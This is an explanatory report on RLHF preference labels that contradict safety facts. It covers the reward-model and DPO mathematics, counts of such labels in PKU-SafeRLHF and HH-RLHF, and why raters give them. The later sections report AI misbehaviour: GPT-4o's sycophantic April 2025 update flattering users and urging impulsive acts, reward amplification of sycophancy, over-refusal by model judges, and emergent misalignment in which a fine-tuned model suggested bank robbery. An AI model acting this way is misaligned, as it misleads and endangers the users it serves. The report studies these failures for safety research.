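# What to do with preference labels that contradict known safety facts

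## What is a preference label that contradicts a safety fact?

Developers turn a language model into an assistant in several stages, one of which trains it on comparisons. A comparison consists of a prompt, two answers, and a preference label, which records which answer a rater preferred. The rater may be a person or another model. The preferred answer is called the chosen answer, and the other is the rejected answer. This kind of training became famous with ChatGPT as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) counts it as one of three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on raw text, along with imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. Developers use comparisons to teach what is hard to write down as a rule, including tone, style,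 tact and, from early on, safety.

A preference label contradicts a safety fact when the rater prefers an answer that would hurt anyone who followed it over one that would not. Real datasets contain such labels. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), even clinicians sometimes chose the answer they had rated worse on safety. A developer who finds such a label can throw it out, reverse it, give it less weight, or keep it as evidence of the rater's taste. Each option treats the label differently in the mathematics of training.

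### How comparisons train a model

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. A rater wrote a prompt, read two answers sampled from two different versions of the model, and had to pick one. The rater also recorded how strong the preference was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Developers collect choices because, as Lambert notes, people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

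A choice has only a winner and a loser, and training needs a quantity that it can raise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how choices come about. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The log-odds of preferring A equal A's score minus B's. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so the scale has no fixed zero point. A high score therefore means only that a response is better than the alternatives, not that it is good or safe.

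A reward model is a model that developers train to estimate these scores. For each comparison they compute a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

reward-model loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's choice, which is calculated from the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13. If the two are level, it is 0.69, and if the chosen answer trails by 2 points, it is 2.13. Training therefore pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's, whatever the rater's reason for choosing it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It adds that the Bradley-Terry model does not imply that human values really are a single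 number. The score stands for whatever the rater was attending to, so if raters were attending to fluency, the reward model will largely score fluency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling many raters' choices produces a summary of their votes under a particular sampling scheme, with no neutral "human preference" behind it.

Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the version they started from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution: the best language model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Here β sets the strength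 of the penalty. Solving backwards for the score gives β times the logarithm of how far the answer's probability has moved, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses score differences only, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

DPO loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. Each update is larger when the model's implied scores rank the rejected answer above the chosen one. DPO and the reward-model loss both have the form −ln σ(gap) and differ only in how the gap is computed, so the algebra for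 each treatment of a label is the same in both.

### Fact, policy and value judgement

A preference label can conflict with a fact about harm, a written policy, or someone's value judgement. People who clean datasets often call all three "unsafe", though some can be known with much more certainty than others.

One fact about harm is that mixing bleach and ammonia releases toxic gas. The Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners* identifies the gases as chloramines and lists the effects of breathing them, from coughing and nausea to chest pain, pneumonia and fluid in the lungs. Exposure to chlorine and chloramine gases most often happens when people mix household cleaners, according to the medical report *Chloramine/Chlorine Injury Treated with Noninvasive Positive Pressure Ventilation*. This fact does not depend on the country, a company's terms of service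 or a vote among raters, though new evidence could in principle overturn it.

Policies are different because people write them and can change them. Touvron and colleagues remark that detailed bomb-making instructions "could be considered helpful but is unsafe according to our safety guidelines", and another developer's guidelines may draw the line elsewhere. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) published a widely used dataset of answers with safety marks covering 19 categories of harm. When *CourtGuard* (2026) judged answers from that dataset again under a stricter rubric, some of the marks flipped. The flips were systematic. Most were on borderline answers that set out harm-relevant facts in a neutral tone, which the stricter rubric counted as helping someone do harm. A person can therefore be certain what a policy requires without knowing whether it requires the right thing.

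Reference books are even less able to settle value judgements. Lambert gives the example of choosing the better of two poems about an optimistic goldfish, which has no right answer, unlike the question of who is president of the United States. Many disputes over safety also involve a value judgement. For example, two raters can agree on the accident statistics for a risky sport and still disagree about whether an adult who asks about it should get a frank account of how people do it or a warning.

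Strictly, then, only the fact about harm is known. The toxicity of chloramine does not by itself forbid any answer, because an "ought" does not follow from an "is" alone. To get a constraint, a condition that every acceptable answer must meet, we have to add the premise that a cleaning tip should not poison the person who asked for it. Practically everyone accepts that premise, very likely including the raters who preferred the dangerous tip, so the constraint is about as secure as the chemistry. Many written rules depend more heavily on the added premise, because somebody had to decide how likely a harm must be, and how much useful information is worth giving up to avoid it.

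A rater who prefers the dangerous tip may not know the chemistry, or may have been judging the prose. The label therefore contradicts the constraint that developers draw from the fact, rather than the fact itself. The checker, which is the expert, rule or model that decides whether an answer breaks the constraint, can also be wrong. It can misclassify an answer even when it relies on the correct fact. For example, it may confuse "never mix bleach with ammonia" with "mix bleach with ammonia" because they share most of their words.

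### The four cells

Suppose the checker has marked both answers in every comparison. *BSO* (2026), a paper on training for safety, represents each comparison this way, as a prompt, a chosen answer, a rejected answer, and a yes-or-no safety mark for each answer. The two marks have four possible combinations, and Touvron and colleagues reported how the safety part of their own data divided among them.

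| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | How the label stands to the constraint | Share of Llama 2 safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | They agree | 18% |
| Safe | Safe | Both answers pass; the label records taste | 47% |
| Unsafe | Safe | Contradicting label | None: left out |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Both-unsafe pair | 35% |

Only the third row contains contradicting labels. Meta's team excluded it because they believed people would prefer the safer answer anyway, so their figures don't show how often raters chose the less safe one.

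In the both-unsafe pairs in the fourth row, the chosen answer is also dangerous, but the label can still be correct. Suppose one answer recommends mixing bleach and ammonia outdoors and another recommends doing it in a closed bathroom. A rater who prefers the outdoor version is probably right. Reversing the label would make matters worse, but keeping it still trains the model to favour a recipe for toxic gas. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is merely better than the alternative shown, and that a model can learn from comparisons in which every answer is wrong. Problems arise when someone reads "chosen" as "safe". Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, warn of this in PKU-SafeRLHF, where the chosen answer is only the safer of the two and is often harmful itself.

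At least one training method, SafeDPO, treats contradicting labels and both-unsafe pairs differently. As *Suan* (2026) describes it, this variant of DPO uses safety marks to reverse a contradicting label but discards a pair if both answers are unsafe. Whichever way such a pair is labeled, the preferred answer is unsafe.

### The bleach example

This report uses one invented example for its arithmetic. A user asks how to get a bathroom really clean. One answer is fluent and confident but recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. The other is plainer and recommends using one product, following the label, rinsing, and opening a window. The example is realistic. Newshub (2023) reported that a New Zealand supermarket's AI recipe bot produced a recipe for an "aromatic water mix" when a user entered ammonia and bleach as ingredients.

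Suppose raters compare the two answers 1,000 times in each of two cases. They prefer the dangerous tip 300 times in case A and 600 times in case B, and the safe answer the rest of the time. Every vote for the dangerous tip is a contradicting label, so contradicting labels are a minority in case A and a majority in case B.

What scores would a reward model learn from these votes alone? The total loss is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing the safe answer equals the share of votes it received. Under Bradley-Terry the score gap is then the logarithm of the odds:

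- Case A: ln(700/300) = 0.85 in favour of the safe answer.
- Case B: ln(400/600) = −0.41, so the dangerous tip scores higher.

These figures use every label as the raters gave it. The example is simpler than real data, where the same pair rarely appears twice and a reward model has to generalise from features that many pairs share, such as fluency. The 1,000 votes represent what a reward model would learn from a large dataset about similar pairs.

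### One formula for the treatments

A developer who decides to do something about the contradicting labels can replace the loss on each of them with a mixture:

treated loss = a × loss(label as given) + b × loss(label reversed)

"Reversed" means the chosen and rejected answers swap places. Every other comparison in the dataset stays at a = 1, b = 0. The treatments differ only in the two coefficients.

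| Treatment | (a, b) | What happens to the contradicting label |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | (1, 0) | It trains the model like any other label |
| Discard | (0, 0) | It drops out of training |
| Relabel | (0, 1) | The safe answer becomes the chosen one |
| Downweight | (w, 0), with w between 0 and 1 | It pushes the same way, less hard |
| Soft label | (1 − q, q), with q between 0 and 1 | It counts partly each way |

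The soft label comes from work on noisy data. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that a recorded label is the reverse of the correct one with probability ε, the flip rate, which is below one half. An existing method, conservative DPO, gives the recorded and reversed losses for every label the coefficients (1 − ε, ε). The paper's robust DPO subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it and divides both coefficients by 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 10%, the coefficients are (1.125, −0.125), which on average cancels the effect of random flips. Both methods apply one flip rate to the whole dataset. In the table above, q applies only to the contradicting labels, and it may well exceed one half if the developer trusts the checker more than the rater.

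The formula also gives the score gap for the bleach example directly. With S votes for the safe answer and D contradicting labels, the loss is smallest when

gap in favour of the safe answer = ln[ (S + b × D) / (a × D) ]

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives the raw figures of 0.85 and −0.41. When a is zero, as it is for discarding and relabelling, the denominator is also zero and the votes no longer determine a finite gap.

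Keeping the label as evidence of taste has no row of its own in the table, because it leaves the coefficients at (1, 0) and changes which model the label trains. Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Ji and colleagues had raters record which answer was more helpful separately from which was less harmful. With this separation, the 300 or 600 votes for the bleach tip train only the model of what raters like, and they may be accurate evidence of that. A separate safety model or checker then has to stop the tip from reaching anyone.

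## How common are such labels, and why do raters give them?

In two public datasets where a count is possible, labels that contradict known safety facts make up roughly 0.3% and 1.8% of comparisons. Most of the much larger figures in circulation count pairs in which both answers were unsafe or both were safe. The small shares are also a little misleading, because few comparisons offer a choice between a safe answer and an unsafe one. In one of the two datasets, raters who had that choice picked the unsafe answer nearly one time in five.

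### Counting the right cell

One alarming figure comes from an audit of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), which developers have used to train more than 200 models. About 73% of it is a "helpful" part, for which crowdworkers asked a model for advice and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the remaining "harmless" part, they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, drew a tenth of the harmless part, about 4,200 conversations, and labelled the chosen answers by hand:

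- 11.8% were acceptable. The model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
- 44.5% were unhelpful. The model produced nonsense, repeated the question or asked for more information, and did no harm because it had failed.
- 43.7% were harmful. The answer gave the provocateur what they wanted, or contained harmful opinions about minority groups.

Anthropic asked raters only which answer was more harmful, without defining harm, and treated the other answer as the chosen one. Raters who saw two harmful answers had no way to say so, so a harmful chosen answer doesn't show that the rater preferred harm. Chehbouni and colleagues infer that raters chose harmful answers only because the alternatives were worse. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the audit, which labelled no rejected answers. The 43.7% is therefore an upper limit on the share of contradicting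 labels in the harmless part.

Counting such labels requires knowing whether each answer in a pair is safe. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to mark the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF and the single-turn part of HH-RLHF as safe or unsafe. They kept only the pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, and called the resulting dataset PiKacHHU.

| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
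|---|---|---|
| Pairs before filtering | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Chosen answer unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected answer safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Pairs kept | 16.0% | 8.0% |

Both datasets appear flawed. In PKU-SafeRLHF, four out of five chosen answers are unsafe, and in HH-RLHF, nearly nine out of ten rejected answers are safe. Combining these figures with the share of pairs kept gives the number of contradicting labels.

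Take PKU-SafeRLHF. If 82.2% of the chosen answers are unsafe, 17.8% are safe. Pairs with an unsafe rejected answer account for 16.0 points of that, so the other 1.8 points must be pairs in which both answers are safe. Rejected answers are safe in 2.1% of all pairs. Subtracting the 1.8% leaves 0.3% in which the rejected answer is safe and the chosen one is not. The same steps for HH-RLHF give 93.4 − 8.0 = 85.4% with both answers safe, and 87.2 − 85.4 = 1.8% contradicting. In one line:

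contradicting share = chosen unsafe + rejected safe + kept − 100%

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | **0.3%** | **1.8%** |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |

The raw counts are consistent with this. Kumar and colleagues kept 6,962 and 3,969 pairs, or 16.02% and 8.04% of the totals. Based on those figures, contradicting pairs make up 0.32% and 1.84% of the totals, or about 140 and 900 pairs. Rounding in the published percentages could move each result by a tenth of a percentage point. The calculation also assumes that the filter removed pairs only because of their safety marks, as the paper describes.

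So the 82.2% consists almost entirely of both-unsafe pairs, and the 87.2% almost entirely of both-safe ones. The paper's examples can mislead here. In one PKU-SafeRLHF pair, a user asks how to hide a licence plate in order to steal petrol. The chosen answer offers a suggestion, and the rejected one only asks whether anything would help. Kumar and colleagues call the safety labels in this dataset "effectively inverted", which fits this pair, but by their numbers only about one pair in 300 is like it. In their HH-RLHF example, a user asks for a senator's home address. The chosen answer is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. Neither gives the address, so on a plain reading both are safe and the label records a preference for a willing tone.

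Developers may find it more useful to know how often raters chose the unsafe answer when exactly one of the two answers was safe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, raters did so in 0.3 of every 16.3 such pairs, or about 2%. In HH-RLHF, they did so in 1.8 of every 9.9, or about 18%.

The cell of contradicting labels is clearly small next to its neighbours, but its exact size is uncertain because one model judge made every safety call, and a low error rate in a large cell can greatly change the count in a small one. When Kumar and colleagues compared the judge with their own reading of 200 answers to test prompts, it agreed with them 93% of the time, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had passed an answer that they considered unsafe. If it wrongly passed the chosen answer in one of every fifty HH-RLHF pairs that it marked safe on both sides, the number of contradicting labels would nearly double. The hand-labelled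 audit also suggests that the judge was somewhat lenient. The audit's 43.7% of the harmless part is about 12% of the whole dataset, compared with the judge's 6.6%, though the judge saw only single-turn conversations and applied a different definition of harm.

### The question the rater answered

The gap between 2% and 19% is probably due in large part to what each dataset asked raters to judge. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the chosen answer in this count is the one that raters considered safer. Raters could also see safety marks and comments from GPT-4 while comparing the answers, so to give a contradicting label they had to go against what they were shown. Most of HH-RLHF records which answer was more helpful, and the more helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the dangerous one.

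Raters who faithfully follow guidelines that separate helpfulness from safety will produce labels that contradict known safety facts, even though the labels accurately answer the question the raters were asked. Under the guidelines from Ji and colleagues, complete and correct bomb-making instructions earn top marks on everything but safety. In one worked example, the shorter of two sets of instructions for stealing corporate secrets is better because it is more concise. In a pair from their dataset about hacking a government database, the helpfulness label favours one answer and the harmlessness label favours the other, and both labels are correct.

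This explanation works less well for the bleach example because someone cleaning a bathroom doesn't want toxic gas, whereas the would-be bomber wants the dangerous answer. Ji and colleagues put accuracy first among the criteria for helpfulness, so a tip that would injure the user should lose even on helpfulness alone, and a rater who prefers it has probably missed something.

Instructions can also be too vague, as when some of OpenAI's raters favoured answers that gave a suicide hotline for the United States only. Others leave no room for a correct response. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave 50 people a multiple-choice quiz in which three of the 30 questions had no right option. The paper's claim that over 80% of participants struggled doesn't fit its own averages, which imply that at least 29 of the 50 noticed all three. Still, 14 people in this small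 sample noticed none of them and picked a wrong option every time because the form asked them to pick one. Forced choices of this kind produce the labels in the both-unsafe cell. An escape option helps, and Góral and colleagues point out that Meta let raters for its later Llama 3 models write their own answer when neither option was satisfactory.

### Ignorance and persuasive prose

A rater who has never heard of chloramine has no reason to mark down a fluent but unsafe answer. There is little direct evidence that raters don't know safety facts, but Góral and colleagues also sampled 50 knowledge questions from HH-RLHF and judged over 40% of the chosen answers factually wrong. The sample is small and, as in the audits, a wrong answer may have beaten a worse one, but factual errors often did not stop an answer from being chosen. Ji and colleagues tried to limit the problem by telling raters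 to look facts up and to withdraw questions that needed expert knowledge.

Unlike carelessness, ignorance is shared among raters. If most people don't know that two cleaning products react, and ten more people are asked, most of them will make the same mistake. This is one way contradicting labels can become the majority, as in case B of the bleach example.

Raters who don't know a safety fact are more likely to be misled when an answer is well written. They can easily see a confident tone and a full set of steps, but they will notice a missing warning only if they already know it should be there. Preference labels can also reward sycophancy, which is when a model tells users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper led by Mrinank Sharma, found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and that they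 sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. If a user writes that they have always mixed their cleaning products and asks for the best ratio, a rater may well prefer the answer that agrees with the user.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw genuine answers, hallucinations (confident answers that the model had made up) and refusals. Wherever refusals occurred, people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less with hallucinations and least with refusals, so they could evidently tell genuine answers from invented ones to some degree. The result suggests that people tend to prefer a confident mistake to an honest "I don't know", but it bears on contradicting labels only indirectly, because participants scored satisfaction and didn't compare pairs for safety.

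### Slips and answers without an opinion

Some labels don't reflect any judgement of the two answers. The rater may have clicked the wrong button, skimmed, or wanted to finish. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) estimated the effect of careless voting on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and their votes are used to rank the models. If 10% of the votes came from people who didn't care, it estimated, two of the three models it examined could move five places in the ranking. The 10% is an assumption, because nobody had measured how many such voters there are.

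Random slips can't be the main cause when most labels on similar pairs contradict the safety fact. Suppose every rater in the bleach example meant to choose the safe answer. To produce the 300 contradicting labels in case A, raters would have to slip 30% of the time, which is a lot for a choice between two short answers. In case B, they would have to slip 60% of the time, which is more often than if they guessed at random.

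Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a less obvious failure, in which raters score items they have no opinion on. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions this way to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When asked again months later, they can give answers that are close to random. To look for this in AI data, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets with 100-point scales for near-identical items that the same person had scored. In PRISM, where people scored models' answers, 20% of these pairs differed by 15 points or more. In PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a prompt was, 36% did.

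They then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which a rater had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as cases where the rater had no opinion. One person, for example, gave a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14, raters seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, based on what struck them at the time. Four looked like confusion or careless reading, as when a rater gave an answer that merely repeated the prompt 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. Only one looked like a real view that had not yet settled.

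Raters can also be inconsistent on safety questions. One PluriHarms rater gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Across the dataset, raters in the more consistent half scored harm 13 points higher on average than those in the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

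If that pattern holds for comparisons, inconsistent raters would tilt the data towards the unsafe answer, and a single flip rate for all labels would describe their errors poorly. It may not hold, because these raters scored items one at a time, and Ghafouri and colleagues grant that choosing between two concrete answers can be easier. The scale may also explain part of the pattern, because someone who gives nearly everything a harm score of 95 has little room to be inconsistent. The paper leaves open whether filtering raters in this way would improve a reward model.

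### Dislike of refusals

Raters sometimes knowingly reject the safe answer, because it is often a refusal and people dislike refusals. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) trained a classifier to recognise refusals and applied it to almost 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Voters there don't see the models' names until they have voted, and they can choose either answer, declare a tie or say that both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). With four options, even a normal answer wins well under half the time.

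| Type of answer | Wins against all answers | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Refusal because the model lacks the ability or information | 16% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 4% |

Voters therefore penalized a model more for refusing on ethical grounds than for being unable to help. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgement on the user. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, objects that the study made no causal adjustment, so some of the penalty could reflect the kinds of prompts and models that produce refusals. This objection applies less to the 4% figure because both answers respond to the same prompt, although they still come from different models.

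Kireyev's own method gives better evidence of cause and effect. Because models' outputs are partly random, the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did next in logs from 15 models. In 7 of the 13 cases with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Some groups of users are therefore averse to refusals, but the aversion varies widely between groups.

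Probably only a minority of the votes against refusals are contradicting labels, because most requests on Chatbot Arena are harmless and answering them breaks no constraint. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper by the site's creators, reports that a moderation filter flagged about 3% of requests as unsafe. *EvalTree* (2025) puts toxic requests at 4.7% and warns that its filter misses many. Pasch also found that voters judged refusals less harshly when the prompt was clearly sensitive, such as when it involved something illegal. Many of these votes are therefore complaints about over-refusal, where the model declined an acceptable request. In those cases, the rater may be correctly objecting to a mistaken rule.

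How a model refuses also affects ratings. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants rated several ways of handling the same requests. They reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details. The way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found an answer, and the user's intent explained almost none. Raters seem to react strongly to how an answer treats the user, and much less to whether the refusal protects anyone. Raters who prefer an unsafe answer to a curt refusal may therefore choose the safe answer when it is helpful. The bleach example already has a helpful safe answer, so dislike of refusals can't account for its contradicting labels.

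### When the rater is a model

Many developers now use language models as raters, which changes why such labels occur. Models don't get bored, and they have learned that bleach and ammonia react. They also appear less averse to refusals than people are. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that model judges reward ethical refusals more than human users do, and called this "moderation bias". Labels from such a judge should contradict safety constraints less often but favour over-refusal. Judges newer than this May 2025 finding may behave differently.

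Pasch's earlier paper cites evidence that both human and model raters favour longer answers. Forced choices can also lead models to pick unsafe answers. In 2024, Góral and colleagues gave several models 50 questions with only wrong or unsafe options and told them to pick one anyway. GPT-4o declined 68% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 60%. One question, asked under milder instructions, was about cleaning with household bleach. The options were to leave the container open indoors so that the fumes circulate, or to mix the bleach with ammonia. GPT-4o-mini chose the open container, the less dangerous of the two, much as human raters had chosen between pairs of unsafe answers in the harmless part of HH-RLHF.

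A model that misreads one kind of answer is likely to misread it throughout the dataset, whereas a careless person's mistakes are scattered. Running the same model again adds little new information. A second model may help, but judges can disagree about safety. Of the four that Kumar and colleagues tested on their 200 answers, the best agreed with the human verdict 93% of the time and the worst 82%. The choice of judge therefore affects which labels count as contradicting known safety facts.

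When human and model raters work together, their judgments are hard to separate. In Ji and colleagues' project, GPT-4 agreed with the researchers on 86% of items and the crowdworkers agreed with them on 84%. But the crowdworkers could see GPT-4's recommended labels while they worked, so agreement between the crowdworkers and GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it would be if each had judged alone.

### What each cause implies about the label

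A label that contradicts a known safety fact may reflect the rater's actual taste, an honest mistake or random noise. Identifying the cause usually requires looking for patterns across many labels.

| Cause | Typical pattern in the data | Information in the label |
|---|---|---|
| The question was about helpfulness | A separate question about safety gets the opposite answer | Accurate about helpfulness, silent about safety |
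| Ignorance of the fact | Errors gather on specialist topics, and other lay raters repeat them | Shows what appeals to someone who doesn't know the danger; a majority adds no evidence of safety |
| Persuasive or flattering text | Chosen answers are longer, more confident or closer to the user's views | Informative about style, misleading about content |
| Slip | The rater reverses the choice on a second look, whatever the topic | None as recorded; the opposite label is probably what the rater meant |
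| No real opinion | The same rater's answers scatter, or change with the wording | Little or none, and the opposite label is no better |
| Dislike of refusals | The rejected answer is a refusal, and a more helpful safe answer does better | A real preference, and sometimes a sign that the rule is too strict |
| Bias of a model rater | The same error recurs across the dataset | Mostly about the model; repeating the judgement adds little |

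## What happens if they are left in the training data?

Contradicting labels left in the training data usually have little effect. If most labels on a topic are right, the model still learns the majority's answer, but less strongly. The contradicting labels do real damage when raters share the same mistake, when a topic has few other labels to outweigh them, or when training strongly favors responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers have traced such damage to ordinary preference datasets, but experiments have not established how many contradicting labels are enough to cause it.

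### Random slips and shared mistakes

In the bleach example, random slips shrink the safe answer's lead but don't reverse it unless they affect more than half of the labels. The lead is ln(900/100) = 2.2 points if 10% of raters slip, 0.85 if 30% do, as in case A, and still 0.2 if 45% do.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports how injecting noise into preference labels affected performance on two tasks. Below 30% noise, raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Preference training still improved the models at 45% noise and made them worse only at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

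More data averages out random errors, but not mistakes that raters share. In case B, the dangerous tip keeps its lead of 0.41 no matter how many more raters the developer hires from the same population. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared randomly flipped labels with labels flipped based on answer length, which made shorter answers look better. Once the length-based flips reached 20%, a loss designed for noisy labels did worse than plain DPO.

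Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, used small language models to compare answers because their mistakes, like people's, tend to be systematic. Larger models trained with DPO on these comparisons improved little or not at all in mathematics, database code and safe instruction-following. On the mathematics task, DPO worked once the comparisons were correct, even though the example answers used earlier in training were also unreliable. With unreliable comparisons, DPO helped only under a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, and that penalty also prevented the large changes the model needed.

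### Few labels to outvote them

Only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer directly train a model to choose the safe one, and in HH-RLHF the label prefers the unsafe answer in about 18% of those pairs.

The share can be even higher on a single topic. If a dataset of 260,000 comparisons includes 50 about mixing cleaning products, and raters prefer the dangerous tip in 30 of them, the contradicting labels make up about 0.01% of the dataset but 60% of the labels on that topic. The reward model may still get the answer right by generalising from other safety topics, but those 50 pairs will, on balance, push it towards the wrong answer.

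### What optimisation does with an overrated answer

Training a language model against a reward model magnifies small differences in score through the factor e^(r/β), and a smaller β, which means harder optimisation, magnifies them more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this to prove exactly when an unwanted behaviour becomes more common:

change in the behaviour's rate = Cov( g, e^(r/β) ) / Z

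Here g is 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the average of e^(r/β). Both the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's answers to one prompt. The behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it have a higher average e^(r/β) than the rest. Because the exponential grows fast, a few very high-scoring answers can raise their group's average above the other group's, even if most answers in their group score badly.

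Suppose the starting model gives the dangerous bleach tip 5% of the time. The table applies the formula to cases A and B, and to a variant of case A in which one in a hundred dangerous answers is written well enough to score one point above the safe answer.

| | Dangerous tips at β = 1 | Dangerous tips at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Case A (30% contradicting labels) | 2.2% | 0.001% |
| Case B (60% contradicting labels) | 7.3% | 75% |
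| Case A with a rare, overrated wording | 2.3% | 92% |

In plain case A, optimisation almost eliminates the dangerous tip even though the developer left in 300 contradicting labels. In the variant, mild optimisation also makes the tip rarer, so a developer who tested the model at that stage would see nothing wrong. With stronger optimisation, the model gives the overrated wording most of the time. Real training only approximates this ideal, and it has little to amplify if the starting model almost never produces a dangerous answer. But Shapira and colleagues measured rewards across several models and datasets and found that they often favoured agreement with a user's false belief, and that this predicted which way the model would drift.

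### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

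A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

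Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and several were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small share of them. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

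The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, including thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. A fault that users like will look like an improvement in a test that measures user preference.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception and hallucination block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer some users an early trial phase. Its explanation is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so the separate effect of the thumbs ratings is unknown. Users also rated single answers rather than comparing them. Still, the episode shows that sincere user approval can make a widely used model behave less safely.

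### Training on bad advice

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can also make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The first demonstration, in early 2025, used insecure computer code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues extended it to advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then trained GPT-4o to imitate one set of answers and asked it 44 unrelated questions. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because raters are more likely to miss it.

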